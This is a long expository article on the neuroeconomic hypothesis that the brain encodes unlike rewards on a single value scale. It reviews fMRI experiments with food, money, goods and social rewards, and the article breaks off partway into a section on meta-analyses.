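# The common-currency hypothesis: does the brain encode all value on one scale?

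## What the common-currency hypothesis claims

According to the common-currency hypothesis, the brain represents the value of unlike rewards (food, consumer goods, money, the approval of other people) on one scale, and people choose between them by comparing where they fall on it. The hypothesis comes from neuroeconomics, the study of how brains produce economic choices. Its defenders usually locate the scale in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex (vmPFC), the lower middle part of the frontal lobes, and in the ventral striatum, a region deep in the forebrain.

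The hypothesis tries to explain how people choose between rewards that have no obvious measure in common. Choosing between one portion of soup and two is easy, because more is usually better. It is harder to compare a good meal with helping a friend move house, but people make such choices all day, and in a fairly orderly way. If the price of the meal rises far enough, most people will help the friend instead. At some lower price, a person would be equally willing to do either. These points of indifference give an exchange rate, which is the amount of one reward that a person treats as equal to a unit of another.

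Subjective value is how much a given person wants an option. Stott and Redish (2015), in *Representations of Value in the Brain*, count among its ingredients the size of the reward, the chance of getting it, the delay and the effort. Nobody can observe subjective value directly, so researchers usually estimate it from a person's choices, bids or ratings. They also have to specify which value they mean. Decision value is the value of an option while someone is considering it, and outcome value is the value of a reward when it arrives. Decision value has parts of its own: Rangel and Hare, in *Neural computations associated with goal-directed choice*, separate the value of what an action brings from the cost of the action, and define

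action value = stimulus value − action cost.

In the example of the evening with the friend, the gratitude belongs to the first term and the sore back to the second. The hypothesis doesn't require value to be a feeling. *The case for value as a common currency in decision-making* (Sripada, 2026), a recent defence of the hypothesis, defines value by its effect on decisions and leaves open how it is linked to pleasure and pain.

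### Utility as a description, value as a mechanism

Economists already had a concept that looks much like subjective value, called utility. In the 1930s Paul Samuelson showed that people who choose consistently behave as if they attached a utility to each option and took the option with the most. Glimcher (2022) illustrates inconsistency with a person who will pay a cent to swap a pear for an orange, another cent to swap the orange for an apple, and a third to swap the apple for the original pear. That person has lost three cents and gained nothing. If someone's choices never form a cycle like this, an economist can assign numbers to the options so that the person always chooses the one with the highest number.

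The numbers summarise the choices without describing what goes on in the chooser's head. Samuelson intended this. Spurrett (2018) recounts in *The Descent of Preferences* that Samuelson set out to free the theory of consumer behaviour from the older psychological notion of utility, and that the economists who kept the word mostly used it without claiming anything about the mind.

Many neuroeconomists drop the "as if" and treat value as a physical quantity that exists before a choice and helps to cause it. According to *The Emerging Standard Neurobiological Model of Decision Making* (Wu and Glimcher, 2018), consistent choosers behave as they do because their brains represent subjective value, measured in action potentials (the electrical pulses of nerve cells) per second. In this model, one network learns and stores the values. Another compares the values of the options on offer through competition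 between groups of neurons, and the option with the most activity is chosen.

The two readings have different implications when people choose inconsistently. Suppose an employer likes two job candidates about equally, and a third, very similar to the first, then draws support away from the first and leaves the second ahead. No fixed utility function fits that pattern, so the economist's description fails. Sripada argues that a common-currency mechanism could still exist, because the process that assembles the values may depend on attention and on which comparisons a person makes. Wu and Glimcher go further and expect subjective value to match choice, apart from some randomness, even when choice violates utility theory.

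A quantity that may shift with every choice can explain any choice, so the mechanistic claim is empty unless someone can measure the quantity separately from the behaviour it supposedly causes. This is a large part of why researchers turned to brain scans to study the question.

It also matters what kind of scale the brain is supposed to have. An ordinal scale gives only an order. If the numbers 1, 2 and 3 describe someone's preferences among three fruits, then 1, 2 and 100 describe them equally well, as does any other assignment that keeps the order. A cardinal scale also gives the sizes of the gaps. In 1944 John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed how to get gaps out of choices between gambles. If a person is indifferent between an orange for certain and a coin toss between an apple and a pear, then the orange lies halfway between the other two:

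u(orange) = ½ u(apple) + ½ u(pear).

Even this method leaves the zero and the unit arbitrary. One can replace u with a·u + b, for any positive a, just as one can replace Celsius with Fahrenheit. The method therefore gives no meaning to the claim that an apple has twice the utility of an orange.

Unlike utilities, firing rates have a natural zero and meaningful ratios. They run from zero to about a thousand pulses per second, and forty pulses per second is twice twenty. Wu and Glimcher conclude that a neural measurement cannot be a measurement of utility itself. Where theory supplies a cardinal utility, neuroeconomists look for signals that rise linearly with it. Where it does not, they look for signals that at least preserve the order of utilities. Sripada's definition of a common currency requires the scale to carry the sizes of values, or of the differences between them, so a brain that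 stored only a ranking of options would not have a common currency in his sense, however well it chose.

### From a requirement to a place in the brain

The argument for a single scale came before the evidence. In 1996 the psychologists Shizgal and Conover claimed that orderly choice is possible only if the utility of all competing resources lies on one dimension. Montague and Berns (2002), in *Neural Economics and the Biological Substrates of Valuation*, applied the claim to the brain. An animal has to decide whether to chase new prey or keep chewing its last kill, and whether to run from the predator it sees in the bushes or the one it hears. They argued that these options have no natural common measure, so the animal needs an internal currency. They proposed that circuits joining the striatum to the orbitofrontal cortex (OFC), the frontal cortex above the eyes, convert different kinds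 of future reward into this currency. At that time, the proposal rested more on the need for a currency than on evidence of one. Their own human experiments used squirts of juice and water to study how the brain responds to predictable and unpredictable rewards, not how it trades one reward against another.

Seven years later, Kable and Glimcher (2009) gave a more definite outline in *The Neurobiology of Decision*, with a valuation stage in the vmPFC and associated parts of the striatum, followed by a choice stage in lateral prefrontal and parietal areas. Levy and Glimcher (2011) then tested the common scale itself in *Comparing Apples and Oranges*. They reasoned that because people can choose between different kinds of reward, the circuits that value those rewards must converge somewhere, and that economic theory suggests a common scale at that point. Their 2012 review, the usual reference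 for the hypothesis, pooled thirteen imaging studies and placed the currency in a small part of the vmPFC and OFC. In its abstract, reproduced in a 2014 commentary that borrows the review's title, *The root of all value*, Levy and Glimcher also present their result as "a tool for measuring preferences neurobiologically".

That phrase is of some interest to people who design value learners, AI systems that try to infer a person's preferences from data about them. Such a system needs the exchange rates between those preferences, and the forum post *Relative exchange rate between preferences* makes finding a general formula for them the AI's task. A neural signal on one scale might supply the rates more directly than behaviour does, since behaviour also reflects habit and error.

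Much of this work rests on an argument that Sripada nicknames "How else?". If a person stored a separate exchange rate for every pair of n kinds of reward, they would need n(n − 1)/2 rates, which is 45 for ten kinds and 4,950 for a hundred. With a single scale, they would need only one value for each kind. The separate rates would also have to agree with one another, which a single scale guarantees. If a meal is worth two cinema tickets and a ticket is worth three coffees, then a meal must be worth six coffees, or the person is open to the same loss as the chooser with the pear.

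Updating makes the difference larger. When a favourite food turns out to cause stomach aches, someone with a single scale lowers one value, while someone with a table has to correct ninety-nine exchange rates. These rates also vary. The fifth coffee of the day is worth less than the first, and water is worth more after a run, so each entry in the table would have to be a schedule of trade-offs, with a different schedule for every state of the body. Sripada claims that without value the storage problem becomes prohibitive even for two goods.

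Spurrett offers an evolutionary version of the hypothesis. Actions differ in how they benefit an animal and in the energy, water, time and exposure to predators they involve, and all of these vary with the animal's surroundings and needs. He argues that representing expected value is an efficient way to allocate effort under those conditions. But he adds that producing and processing the representations also uses resources, and that no actual organism represents value completely and consistently.

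The argument is good evidence that a single scale would be efficient. Valuing everything relative to one familiar good, such as coffee, also takes only n − 1 rates, but coffee is then the common scale. The argument is weaker support for claims about anatomy, because the arithmetic does not require that the scale occupy one brain region, or that a person consult it at every choice. *The root of all value* therefore treats the argument as a reason to look for a certain kind of evidence. Some psychologists, including Walasek and Brown (2023) in *Incomparability and Incommensurability in Choice*, doubt that a universal scale exists.

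### How researchers look for a value signal

The medial part of the OFC overlaps with what many papers call the vmPFC, and Stott and Redish warn that some papers use the two terms as synonyms, so two groups that seem to disagree about a location may just be using different names for the same place. The ventral striatum, which includes the nucleus accumbens, receives dense input from cells that release dopamine, a chemical messenger closely involved in reward learning. Statements of the hypothesis differ in how much weight they give the two regions. The consumer study *Common neural value representations of hedonic and utilitarian products* assigns all types of value in shopping to both, while the 2012 review bases its case on the vmPFC and OFC and allows that other areas may play the same role.

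Most of the human evidence comes from functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks blood oxygen rather than recording neurons. Active brain tissue draws in oxygen-rich blood, the oxygen changes the blood's magnetic properties, and the scanner detects this change as the BOLD signal. Each reading covers a voxel, a small block of tissue that contains a great many cells, and the signal takes several seconds to rise and fall. In one experiment that Montague and Berns describe, volunteers received juice later than they expected, but the experimenters left out the matching condition with early juice because they could not easily separate responses less than four seconds apart. fMRI also cannot directly measure dopamine release.

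Wu and Glimcher treat the BOLD signal as linearly proportional to the average firing rate of local neurons. If they are right, a rise in the signal means that average firing has risen, but we can't tell from the signal which cells are responsible.

To find value in such data, researchers first need a number for each option. They often get it from a Becker-DeGroot-Marschak auction, which *Extrinsic Factors Underlying Food Valuation in the Human Brain* describes for snacks. A volunteer in the scanner sees a snack and bids on it, and a computer then draws a price at random. If the price is no higher than the bid, the volunteer buys the snack at that price; otherwise the volunteer keeps the money. The bid determines whether the volunteer buys the snack but not the price, so the best strategy is to bid what the snack is worth to them. Someone who values it at $2 but bids $3 might have to pay $2.50,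 and if they bid $1, they might miss the chance to buy it for $1.50.

Choices can serve instead of bids. People are a little erratic, so the usual model makes the probability of taking A over B depend on the difference in value:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−k(V(A) − V(B)))).

The constant k measures how closely the choices follow the values. When two options have equal value, the probability of choosing either one is one half, and this point of indifference gives an exchange rate. The researcher looks for the values that make the observed choices most probable.

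The second step joins these numbers to the scan. Brosch and Sander (2013), in *Neurocognitive mechanisms underlying value-based decision-making*, describe the typical procedure, in which the estimated values become a parametric regressor. In its simplest form the researcher fits, for each voxel,

BOLD(t) = b₀ + b₁·E(t) + b₂·V(t) + noise.

Here E(t) is the response expected whenever any option appears on the screen, and V(t) is the same response with its height scaled on each trial to the option's value. If b₂ is reliably above zero across volunteers, activity in that voxel rises with subjective value. Brosch and Sander list half a dozen areas where studies have found this relation, including the vmPFC, ventral striatum, insula and posterior parietal cortex.

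A positive b₂ may reflect salience (how important or arousing something is, whether good or bad) rather than value, because things that people want also tend to hold their attention. Unpleasant options help separate the two, because a value signal should fall for a large loss while a salience signal should rise. Rangel and Hare cite an experiment by Tom and colleagues in which activity in the medial OFC rose with possible gains and fell with possible losses, which supports the value interpretation for that region.

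The other difficulty is that a study may measure different rewards in different units. The coefficient b₂ is the amount of activity per unit of V, so if food is measured in dollars and social approval in rating points, the sizes of the two coefficients can't be compared directly. Both can be positive in the same voxel even if a compliment produces twice the response of a sandwich that the person likes exactly as much. To test whether equally valued rewards produce equal responses, the experimenter has to measure both in the same unit, which requires volunteers to trade one against the other.

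### Five claims under one name

Papers that report support for a common currency have often tested quite different things. It helps to split the hypothesis into five claims.

The weakest claim is overlap, which means that the same brain area responds to the value of several kinds of reward. Finding a positive value regressor for food, money and social reward in the same area of the same people would confirm overlap, and reliably finding a separate area for each kind of value would refute it. This standard is easy to meet. Stott and Redish point out that reward value alters neural firing even in the primary visual cortex, which nobody expects to encode a common currency.

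The shared-code claim is that the same cells or activity patterns signal value whatever the kind of reward. Single neurons that track the value of unlike rewards would confirm this, as would a pattern that a computer learns from food trials and then uses to predict the value of money. The claim would be refuted if separate but intermingled sets of cells in one area encoded the value of food and money, even though an ordinary BOLD analysis would show the two signals overlapping perfectly.

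The third claim, a common scale, is that equally preferred options of different kinds produce equal activity. Levy and Glimcher set this test in 2012, and Brosch and Sander infer that objects that produce equal activation should be equally desirable. A match between the exchange rate computed from brain activity and the one computed from a person's choices would confirm the claim. Consistently greater activity for one kind of reward when the person is indifferent between the options would refute it. The same cells might respond more steeply to food than to money, so a shared code doesn't imply a common scale. Two separate sets of cells could also happen to produce equal totals, so a common scale in the BOLD signal doesn't imply a shared code.

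All three claims could be true of a signal that has no effect on choices. The causal claim is that choices depend on the signal, so changing the signal changes them. This claim gains support if stimulation that raises the signal for one option makes people choose that option more often. It is weakened if choices stay the same after damage has abolished the signal, though how much is debatable. Stott and Redish think the brain probably contains several decision systems, in which case another might take over. Sripada also allows for a currency that operates while a person learns which actions are rewarding and is no longer needed at the moment of choice.

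The last claim is stability, which means that a given value produces the same activity in every context. A snack worth two dollars to someone should evoke the same response whether the alternative is cheap or expensive, and whatever the person's current goal. A response that changed with the context while the snack's worth to the person stayed the same would refute stability. Range adaptation, the rescaling of a neural response to the range of values currently on offer, could be such a change. Rangel and Hare explain why it might be useful: a neuron has a limited range of firing rates, but has to handle stakes of two dollars on one occasion and a hundred thousand on another. Rescaling need not disturb choice, which only requires comparing the available options. But it is a serious problem for an outside observer trying to read value from neural activity, because the same burst of firing could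 stand for one dollar or fifty thousand.

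## Brain-imaging experiments that offer the same people goods, money and social rewards

A study that offers people only snacks can locate a signal for the value of snacks, but not for the value of money or praise. Comparing it with a separate study of money means comparing different participants, scanners and units. Experiments that gave the same people two or more kinds of reward provide better evidence. Most of these tested whether the value signals for different rewards overlap in the brain, and only a few tested the separate question of whether those signals share a common scale.

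### One snack for four euros

Suppose that a volunteer called Anna would just as soon have 4 euros as a certain snack, and 8 euros as two of them. A researcher scans her while she considers offers of both kinds, and fits a straight line to her vmPFC activity for each kind:

activity = a₁ + b₁ × (number of snacks)

activity = a₂ + b₂ × (number of euros).

Overlap predicts only that b₁ and b₂ are both above zero. A common scale predicts equal activity wherever Anna is indifferent. Activity must therefore be the same for one snack as for 4 euros, so a₁ + b₁ = a₂ + 4b₂, and the same for two snacks as for 8 euros, so a₁ + 2b₁ = a₂ + 8b₂. Subtracting the first equation from the second shows that the slope for snacks is four times the slope for euros (b₁ = 4b₂), which means the baselines are equal (a₁ = a₂).

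Here are two brains that Anna might have, with activity in arbitrary units above the baseline:

| Offer | Worth to Anna | Activity with a common scale | Activity with overlap only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 euros | €4 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 1 snack | €4 | 2.0 | 0.8 |
| 8 euros | €8 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| 2 snacks | €8 | 4.0 | 1.6 |

In the last column, activity rises with both rewards, so a standard analysis would find a value signal for each in the same place. But the column gives the wrong exchange rate for Anna. Dividing 0.8 per snack by 0.5 per euro implies that a snack is worth €1.60 to her, so she should prefer 2 euros to the snack, when in fact she would choose the snack.

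People usually want a second snack less than the first. Researchers can allow for this by converting each bundle of snacks into the amount of money a participant would swap for it. If the brain uses a common currency, its activity should then rise by the same amount per euro of value, whether the value comes as food or as cash.

To test this prediction, a researcher has to compare how steeply activity rises with value for each type of reward. Converting every offer into euros and finding a correlation across the pooled trials is not enough. In the last column, activity rises by 0.5 per euro of value for money and by 0.2 for snacks, so the pooled correlation is positive even though the slopes differ. The study also needs enough data to detect such a difference. Finding no significant difference among fifteen or twenty people is weak evidence that there is none.

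### Overlap among goods and money

Chib, Rangel and colleagues (2009), in *Evidence for a Common Representation of Decision Values for Dissimilar Goods*, looked for one brain area that tracks the value of several categories of goods. In their first experiment, nineteen people made real purchasing decisions in the scanner about snacks, trinkets and monetary gambles, with twenty items in each category. An item's value was the amount the participant was willing to pay for it. Activity in the vmPFC rose with value in each category, and one area within the vmPFC showed this pattern for all three.

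*Mapping the Neural Basis of Neuroeconomics with Functional Magnetic Resonance Imaging*, a 2024 review, adds that participants valued the three categories about equally, so the researchers estimated each slope over a similar range of values. It also notes that the result held whatever reference point people used in deciding, so the area was not just responding to one alternative.

This is good evidence of overlap. The experiment measured all three categories in the same unit, willingness to pay, so its design came close to the one Anna's researcher needs. But the main finding is that three slopes are positive in one place, which would also be true of the last column of the table. The paper's abstract nonetheless describes the result as evidence for a common currency. Two of its four authors, Antonio Rangel and John O'Doherty, were more cautious in a later paper with Daniel McNamee. *Category-dependent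 and category-independent goal-value codes in human ventromedial prefrontal cortex* (2013) treats overlapping signals for food, money and social rewards as insufficient evidence of a common currency, and examines patterns of activity instead.

Unpleasant outcomes make overlap somewhat more informative, because they separate value from salience. In *Overlapping Responses for the Expectation of Juice and Money Rewards*, participants chose actions that could win or lose them money, or bring them either apple juice or an unpleasant salty liquid. While they waited for the outcome, activity in partly overlapping areas of the vmPFC rose with the expected value of juice and money. The right anterior insula, a fold of cortex on the side of the brain, also responded to both, but its activity fell as the expected reward rose. Both regions met the standard for overlap, so that standard alone would make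 the insula a candidate for encoding the common currency too.

*Common neural value representations of hedonic and utilitarian products* made a narrower comparison, using 152 books, half chosen as pleasurable reading and half as useful. The researchers recruited 34 people and analysed 27, after dropping four for head movement and three who bid nothing on nearly all the books of one kind. Participants bid 0, 150, 300 or 450 yen for each book in a Becker-DeGroot-Marschak auction. The researchers expected a shared value signal in both the vmPFC and the ventral striatum, and report one in the ventral striatum.

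The paper concludes that consumers value purchases along a single dimension, but books alone are limited evidence for this. The pleasurable books averaged 4.16 on a seven-point scale of how enjoyable they seemed, and the useful ones averaged 3.82, so the two categories were fairly similar, although they differed more in usefulness (3.40 against 4.52). The bids were at least all in the same currency. Positive slopes for both kinds of book show overlap, but a brain that gave pleasure twice the weight of usefulness would also produce them.

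The same participants also saw the books while counting the people and the lines of title text on each cover, a task unrelated to buying. The researchers found no significant shared signal in that condition, so the experiment didn't show that a common currency operates whenever people look at things they might want.

### Subtracting chocolates from pounds

FitzGerald, Seymour and Dolan (2009), in *The Role of Human Orbitofrontal Cortex in Value Comparison for Incommensurable Objects*, looked for brain activity that reflected the difference in value between the two options on the screen, because an area could respond to each option's value without helping to compare them. A difference in value between a box of chocolates and a sum of money only makes sense if both values are in the same unit.

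Participants chose between cash, from £1 to £25 in steps of £3, and bundles of goods. Each bundle held one to three items from two of four types: USB sticks, mugs, boxes of chocolates and boxes of luxury biscuits. The nine sums and seven bundles made 63 pairs, and each pair appeared four times in a session. In one session people chose what they would like to receive. In the other they already had £25 and three of each item, and chose what they would rather give up. A raffle at the end picked one choice from each session to be carried out.

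The researchers fitted a choice curve like the one given earlier to the choices about each bundle, and read off the amount of money at which the participant was indifferent, which gave an exchange rate between goods and money. One participant was indifferent between a box of chocolates and £5.48, and another between two boxes of biscuits and £15.54. People valued bundles at less than the sum of their parts, even when a bundle combined chocolates with a USB stick. This is a little mysterious, because owning chocolates doesn't make a USB stick less useful, but it suggests that people were not simply adding up estimated shop prices.

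FitzGerald and colleagues then looked for brain areas whose activity tracked the sum of the two values, the absolute difference between them, or the probability that the person would take the better option. After correcting for the number of places tested, they found no area that tracked the sum. Activity in the medial OFC rose with the difference, whether people were choosing gains or losses. Activity in the caudate nucleus (an upper part of the striatum) and in a region of frontal cortex involved in movement tracked the choice probability.

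The medial OFC result comes closer to showing a common scale than overlap does, but it doesn't test whether the brain used the same exchange rates as the person. For a bundle worth £10, the true differences from the nine sums are 9, 6, 3, 0, 3, 6, 9, 12 and 15. An area that counted goods at half their real worth would instead compute differences from £5, which are 4, 1, 2, 5, 8, 11, 14, 17 and 20. The two series correlate at about 0.75, so an analysis that looks for the true difference could easily identify an area whose exchange rate is wrong by a factor of two.

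Participants took longer to choose when two options were close in value, so a signal that rises with the difference in value might reflect how easy the choice is. The difference in value is also closely correlated with choice probability. To address part of this problem, the researchers ran the analysis twice, assigning the shared variance first to one variable and then to the other, and reported only areas that were significant both times. The medial OFC was among them, which makes it less likely that its signal was merely choice probability, though it could still reflect some other aspect of ease, such as the person's confidence.

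The sample was also small. Of the sixteen people who took part, the researchers discarded two because their choices gave no usable values and removed two from the imaging analysis for moving their heads, which seems to leave twelve. In regions they had picked beforehand, the researchers accepted results at p < 0.001 without correcting for the number of places tested. They also caution that other researchers would call their "medial orbitofrontal" site the subgenual cingulate cortex.

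Other papers cite this experiment as evidence that the striatum values different kinds of goods together, but its evidence for the ventral striatum is weak. Activity there correlated with how far the total value on offer was above or below what the participant had come to expect, which is closer to a measure of surprise than of value. The correlation seems to have come largely from the gain session. Calculating the expected value also requires a learning rate, and the researchers chose the one that gave the largest effect in the ventral striatum.

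### Food and money at the chooser's own exchange rate

Levy and Glimcher designed their 2011 experiment around the exchange rate itself. Their participants had gone without food and water, and they chose between gambles for money, food and water, both inside and outside the scanner. Outside it, some trials set a reward against more of the same reward, such as a small amount of water for certain against a larger amount that might not come. These choices reveal how much more someone wants a larger portion and how much they dislike risk. Other trials mixed the kinds and set, say, food against money. One can write a simple model of such choices as

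value = s × p × xʳ,

where x is the amount, p is the chance of getting it, and r expresses the person's attitude to risk. The scaling factor s converts one kind of reward into the units of another. If s is 1 for money, its value for food has to come from the mixed trials, because choices between two portions of food stay the same whatever s is.

In the scanner, people chose within one kind of reward at a time. The researchers used the scaling factors from the earlier session to convert the value of each offer to the common unit, then looked for brain activity that followed that value. They had derived the scaling factors from behaviour before looking at the brain data, so the brain data could have failed to match them. And since nobody in the scanner had to compare food with money, a match could not be a by-product of making that comparison.

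The hypothalamus, a small structure at the base of the brain that helps to control hunger, mainly followed the value of food. The posterior cingulate cortex, towards the back of the brain's midline, mainly followed the value of money. The vmPFC and the striatum each contained an area that followed both. In Levy and Glimcher's data set, only the vmPFC significantly represented the two on a common scale. They suggest that the brain values food and money through partly separate networks that converge on a shared one.

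The experiment found overlap in two areas but evidence of a common scale in only one. This doesn't show that the striatum lacks a common scale, because one area can reach statistical significance and another narrowly miss it without the two differing significantly from each other. The books experiment instead found a shared signal in the ventral striatum, though its test was easier to pass.

The experiment compared brain responses to only two kinds of reward, both material, and it measured the exchange rate between them when people were hungry. A person's exchange rate between food and money changes even over an afternoon, so if hunger differed between that session and the scan, the scaling factors would have been somewhat out of date. This kind of error usually makes a real match harder to find, so it calls for more caution about the negative result for the striatum than about the positive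 one for the vmPFC.

Researchers can also look for a common scale in pleasure rather than trade. *The orbitofrontal cortex, food reward, body weight and obesity* describes an fMRI experiment with two physically very different rewards, a taste in the mouth and warmth on the hand. Activity in the same voxels rose with how pleasant people found each one. The lines relating activity to pleasantness had similar slopes and baselines for both rewards. The pooled analysis in Anna's case leaves out this comparison.

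However, the unit was a pleasantness rating, and Anna might give warmth on her hand and a sip of juice the same rating but still pay three times as much for the juice. People may also rate each kind of experience on its own scale, so that the top score means "about as nice as warmth gets" for one and "about as nice as a drink gets" for the other. Equal slopes would then show that the brain fits each kind of reward into a similar range of activity, which is a weaker result than showing that the activity matches the person's exchange rate between rewards.

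Based on this result, the paper argues that the OFC represents rewards on a common scale but not in a common currency, because an animal has to know which reward it is pursuing to act appropriately. If the motor system received only a value of 7, the animal would not know whether to chew or to move closer to the fire. This is a fair point against a currency that erases the identity of the reward. Most versions of the hypothesis can accept it, since the brain could represent both identity and value.

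### Praise, smiles, faces and charity

Social rewards are a harder case, partly because it isn't obvious how to quantify approval. The social experiments also measure value at different stages of a decision. *Economic and social values in the brain*, a 2023 review, adds anticipated value as a third stage alongside decision value and outcome value.

Izuma, Saito and Sadato (2008), in *Processing of Social and Monetary Rewards in the Human Striatum*, measured brain responses to rewards as people received them. Nineteen people gambled for money in one task and learned what others supposedly thought of their character in another. Learning that they had a good reputation activated areas of the striatum that overlapped with those that responded to money. The paper presents this as support for a common neural currency. But participants never had to put a monetary value on a compliment, so the experiment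 could not test for a common scale. Reading a stranger's opinion of oneself also holds attention regardless of what one would pay for it, so salience may explain part of the response.

Lin, Adolphs and Rangel (2012) compared learning in *Social and monetary reward learning engage overlapping neural substrates*. Participants did two versions of a task in which they learned by trial and error which options tended to pay off. In one version they gained or lost money, and in the other they saw pictures of smiling or angry people. The standard model of such learning updates an option's value after every outcome:

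new value = old value + α × (outcome − old value).

The bracketed term is the prediction error, which is positive when the outcome is better than expected, and α sets how fast the person learns. If someone expects 0.5, receives 1 and has an α of 0.2, the value rises to 0.6. Lin and colleagues found that activity in one area of the vmPFC tracked the value of the options at the time of choice for both kinds of reward. Activity in another area of the vmPFC tracked the size of the reward when it came, and activity in areas of the striatum tracked the prediction errors.

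The overlap extended to each step of the learning process, which makes this finding broader than a single region responding to two pleasant things. The angry faces also make it less likely that the signal reflects only salience. The unit is again the weak point, because a model of this kind must assign a number to a smile, and that number need not match what the smile is worth to the person in money.

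Hare, Camerer and colleagues (2010), in *Value computations in ventral medial prefrontal cortex during charitable decision making*, scanned people while they donated to different charities. Activity in the vmPFC correlated with the subjective value of voluntary donations. It also varied with activity in the anterior insula and the posterior superior temporal cortex, areas that researchers associate with understanding other people. They suggest that the vmPFC may combine information from these areas into a value.

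The region overlapped considerably with regions that earlier studies had linked to basic rewards such as food. This overlap is between studies, so it doesn't show that the same people valued a snack and a donation in the same brain region. Correlated activity also doesn't show the direction of influence. The vmPFC might receive signals from the social areas or send signals to them, or all of them might respond to a moving description of the charity.

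*Distinct value signals in anterior and posterior ventromedial prefrontal cortex* (Smith, Hayden and colleagues, 2010) reports the only one of these social experiments in which people traded money for the social reward. In the scanner, people only looked at faces of varying attractiveness and at monetary gains and losses. In a separate market task, they could spend some of the money they had earned on brief views of attractive faces. Each person's spending gave an exchange rate between money and views of faces.

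The front part of the vmPFC responded more to more attractive faces and to larger gains, but its activity did not track how much a person would trade for them. Activity further back predicted how much each person valued faces relative to money, although nobody was making choices at the time. People who paid more for faces showed a relatively larger response to faces there. Even *Incomparability and Incommensurability in Choice*, which argues against a universal scale of value, reports that the posterior vmPFC and OFC track the exchange rate between money and attractive faces.

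Only the back part of the vmPFC behaved as the common-currency hypothesis predicts. The front part showed overlap, but its activity wasn't linked to what people would pay, so a study that measured overlap alone might have picked out the wrong part. The result still doesn't show that activity is equal when a person is indifferent between two rewards. Because it compares people with one another, it would be the same if every participant's brain gave faces half the weight that their spending did. Brain activity would then rank people correctly but give the wrong exchange rate between faces and money for each of them. A photograph of an attractive stranger is also a limited kind of social reward. It offers no approval, friendship or gratitude, and it's not clear that a result about looking at faces applies to being liked.

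Levy and Glimcher tested the common scale most directly, for food and money. Smith and colleagues tested part of it for money and faces. FitzGerald and colleagues used values in pounds and found a signal for the difference between them, which a common scale would explain but cruder arrangements could also produce. The other experiments, including those on praise, smiles and charity, tested only for overlap.

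The overlap isn't complete. In an experiment with erotic pictures and monetary gains, activity in the ventral striatum, anterior insula, anterior cingulate cortex and midbrain tracked the subjective value of both. In the lateral orbitofrontal cortex, however, an area towards the front responded to money and one further back responded to erotic pictures. The researchers linked this difference to evolution, since the front part evolved more recently and money is a recent kind of reward. Such differences are compatible with the common-currency hypothesis if separate areas feed into a shared one, as Levy and Glimcher propose for food and money, but they rule out the idea that every part of the value system responds in the same way to all kinds of reward.

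### The same neurons, or the same computation twice?

*The neurobiology of rewards and values in social decision making* (Ruff and Fehr, 2014) gives two interpretations of the overlap. The first is that the common currency includes social rewards, so the same neurons encode the value of a sandwich and of a friend's approval. Brain areas that process other people's thoughts and feelings would supply the information these neurons use to compute the value of a social reward. The second is that separate neurons are dedicated to social rewards, perhaps because living in groups mattered so much in evolution. These neurons would do the same kind of calculation as the ones for food and money, and might sit right next to them.

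The experiments with social rewards fit both accounts. Both accounts predict that activity in the vmPFC or striatum rises with the value of money and of praise, and both are compatible with the links to social areas that Hare and colleagues found. fMRI can't distinguish between the accounts because it doesn't show which cells are active.

A voxel three millimetres on each side, the size in the books experiment, holds something like a million neurons. To simplify the arithmetic, suppose it holds a thousand, and that Anna values a compliment and 10 euros equally. If every cell adds 10 pulses per second for either reward, the average rise is 10 for either. If instead 500 cells respond only to compliments and the other 500 only to money, each adding 20 pulses per second, the average rise is still 10 for either. The two arrangements produce the same average at every level of value, so we couldn't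 distinguish them by scanning Anna for longer or scanning more people.

The invented voxel can also mislead in the opposite direction. Suppose that 700 of the separate cells respond to money and 300 to compliments, still at 20 pulses per second each. The average rise is now 14 for 10 euros and 6 for the compliment. An observer would see unequal activity at a point of indifference and conclude that there is no common scale, although the active cells fire at the same rate for both rewards. The observer would be wrong if the next stage averages over the active cells, but right if it adds up all the pulses. A mismatch in the BOLD signal is still evidence against a common scale, but it only shows that total activity differs.

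Two routine steps in the analysis reduce spatial detail. Researchers usually blur the images to reduce noise before testing them. FitzGerald and colleagues used a filter that spreads each reading over its surroundings, giving half weight to tissue four millimetres away. Two separate patches closer together than that will tend to merge. Researchers then average across people. If the patch for praise lies slightly to the left of the patch for money in one person and slightly to the right in another, the group map can show a single area that responds to both, even though neither person has such an area. In the juice and money experiment, the reported overlap is at the group level, so it could have arisen this way.

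Some fMRI methods try to recover some of the missing detail. McNamee and colleagues trained a computer on the pattern across many voxels rather than the average in one. Another method relies on the tendency of neural responses to weaken with repetition. The response to money should be smaller just after praise of equal value if money and praise engage the same cells, but not if they engage separate cells. Researchers who used this method in the OFC with rewards of equal value found an area towards the back of its medial part where the response depended on which reward was coming, regardless of which picture had announced it. So at least some cells there probably distinguish between rewards that a person wants equally. Other cells in the same tissue could still signal value alone, and a reduced response can also come from adaptation in cells upstream.

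People will turn down money to keep a friend's good opinion, but will give up that good opinion if the sum is large enough. So even if Ruff and Fehr's dedicated neurons exist, two separate populations of cells would have to influence a single choice. They could send their signals to a further stage that compares them on a common scale, or they could compete directly, with their relative strengths acting as the exchange rate. The people in most of the social experiments never had to make such a choice in the scanner, so those scans could not have detected either process.

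## Meta-analyses of value signals across studies

Most of the experiments with mixed rewards scanned about twenty people, and their results differ on whether the shared value signal lies in the vmPFC, the ventral striatum or both. A meta-analysis pools many studies, so its result depends less on chance findings in any one of them. It can also use the much larger number of experiments that offered only one kind of reward, by comparing where studies of money and studies of food found a value signal. But these studies scanned different people, few of whom had to choose between food and money.

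### From published peaks to a map

In medicine, a meta-analysis usually averages effect sizes. Brain-imaging researchers have rarely been able to do this, because most papers don't include their full statistical maps. Instead, they list peaks, the points where the relation between activity and value was statistically strongest, and give three coordinates for each in a standard brain. For example, (2, 46, −8) is a point in the vmPFC, 2 millimetres to the right of the midline, 46 millimetres in front of a standard landmark and 8 millimetres below it.

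Bartra, McGuire and Kable (2013), in *The valuation system*, used such lists to build maps from 206 studies. They drew a sphere with a radius of 10 millimetres around every peak. For each study, a voxel scored 100 if it fell inside any of that study's spheres and 0 if it didn't, so a study with five neighbouring peaks counted no more than a study with one. They then averaged the scores across studies, which gives a number with a simple meaning:

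share at a voxel = 100 × (studies with a peak within 10 mm) ÷ (all studies in the pool).

Some peaks will land near each other by chance. The studies reported 19 peaks each on average, and a sphere covers 4.12 cubic centimetres, so if peaks were spread evenly across the standard brain, one study's spheres would cover about 3 per cent of it. A share of 20 per cent is far above that, but the map has more than 300,000 voxels, and the highest value among so many will tend to be well above the average even if the peaks are placed at random.

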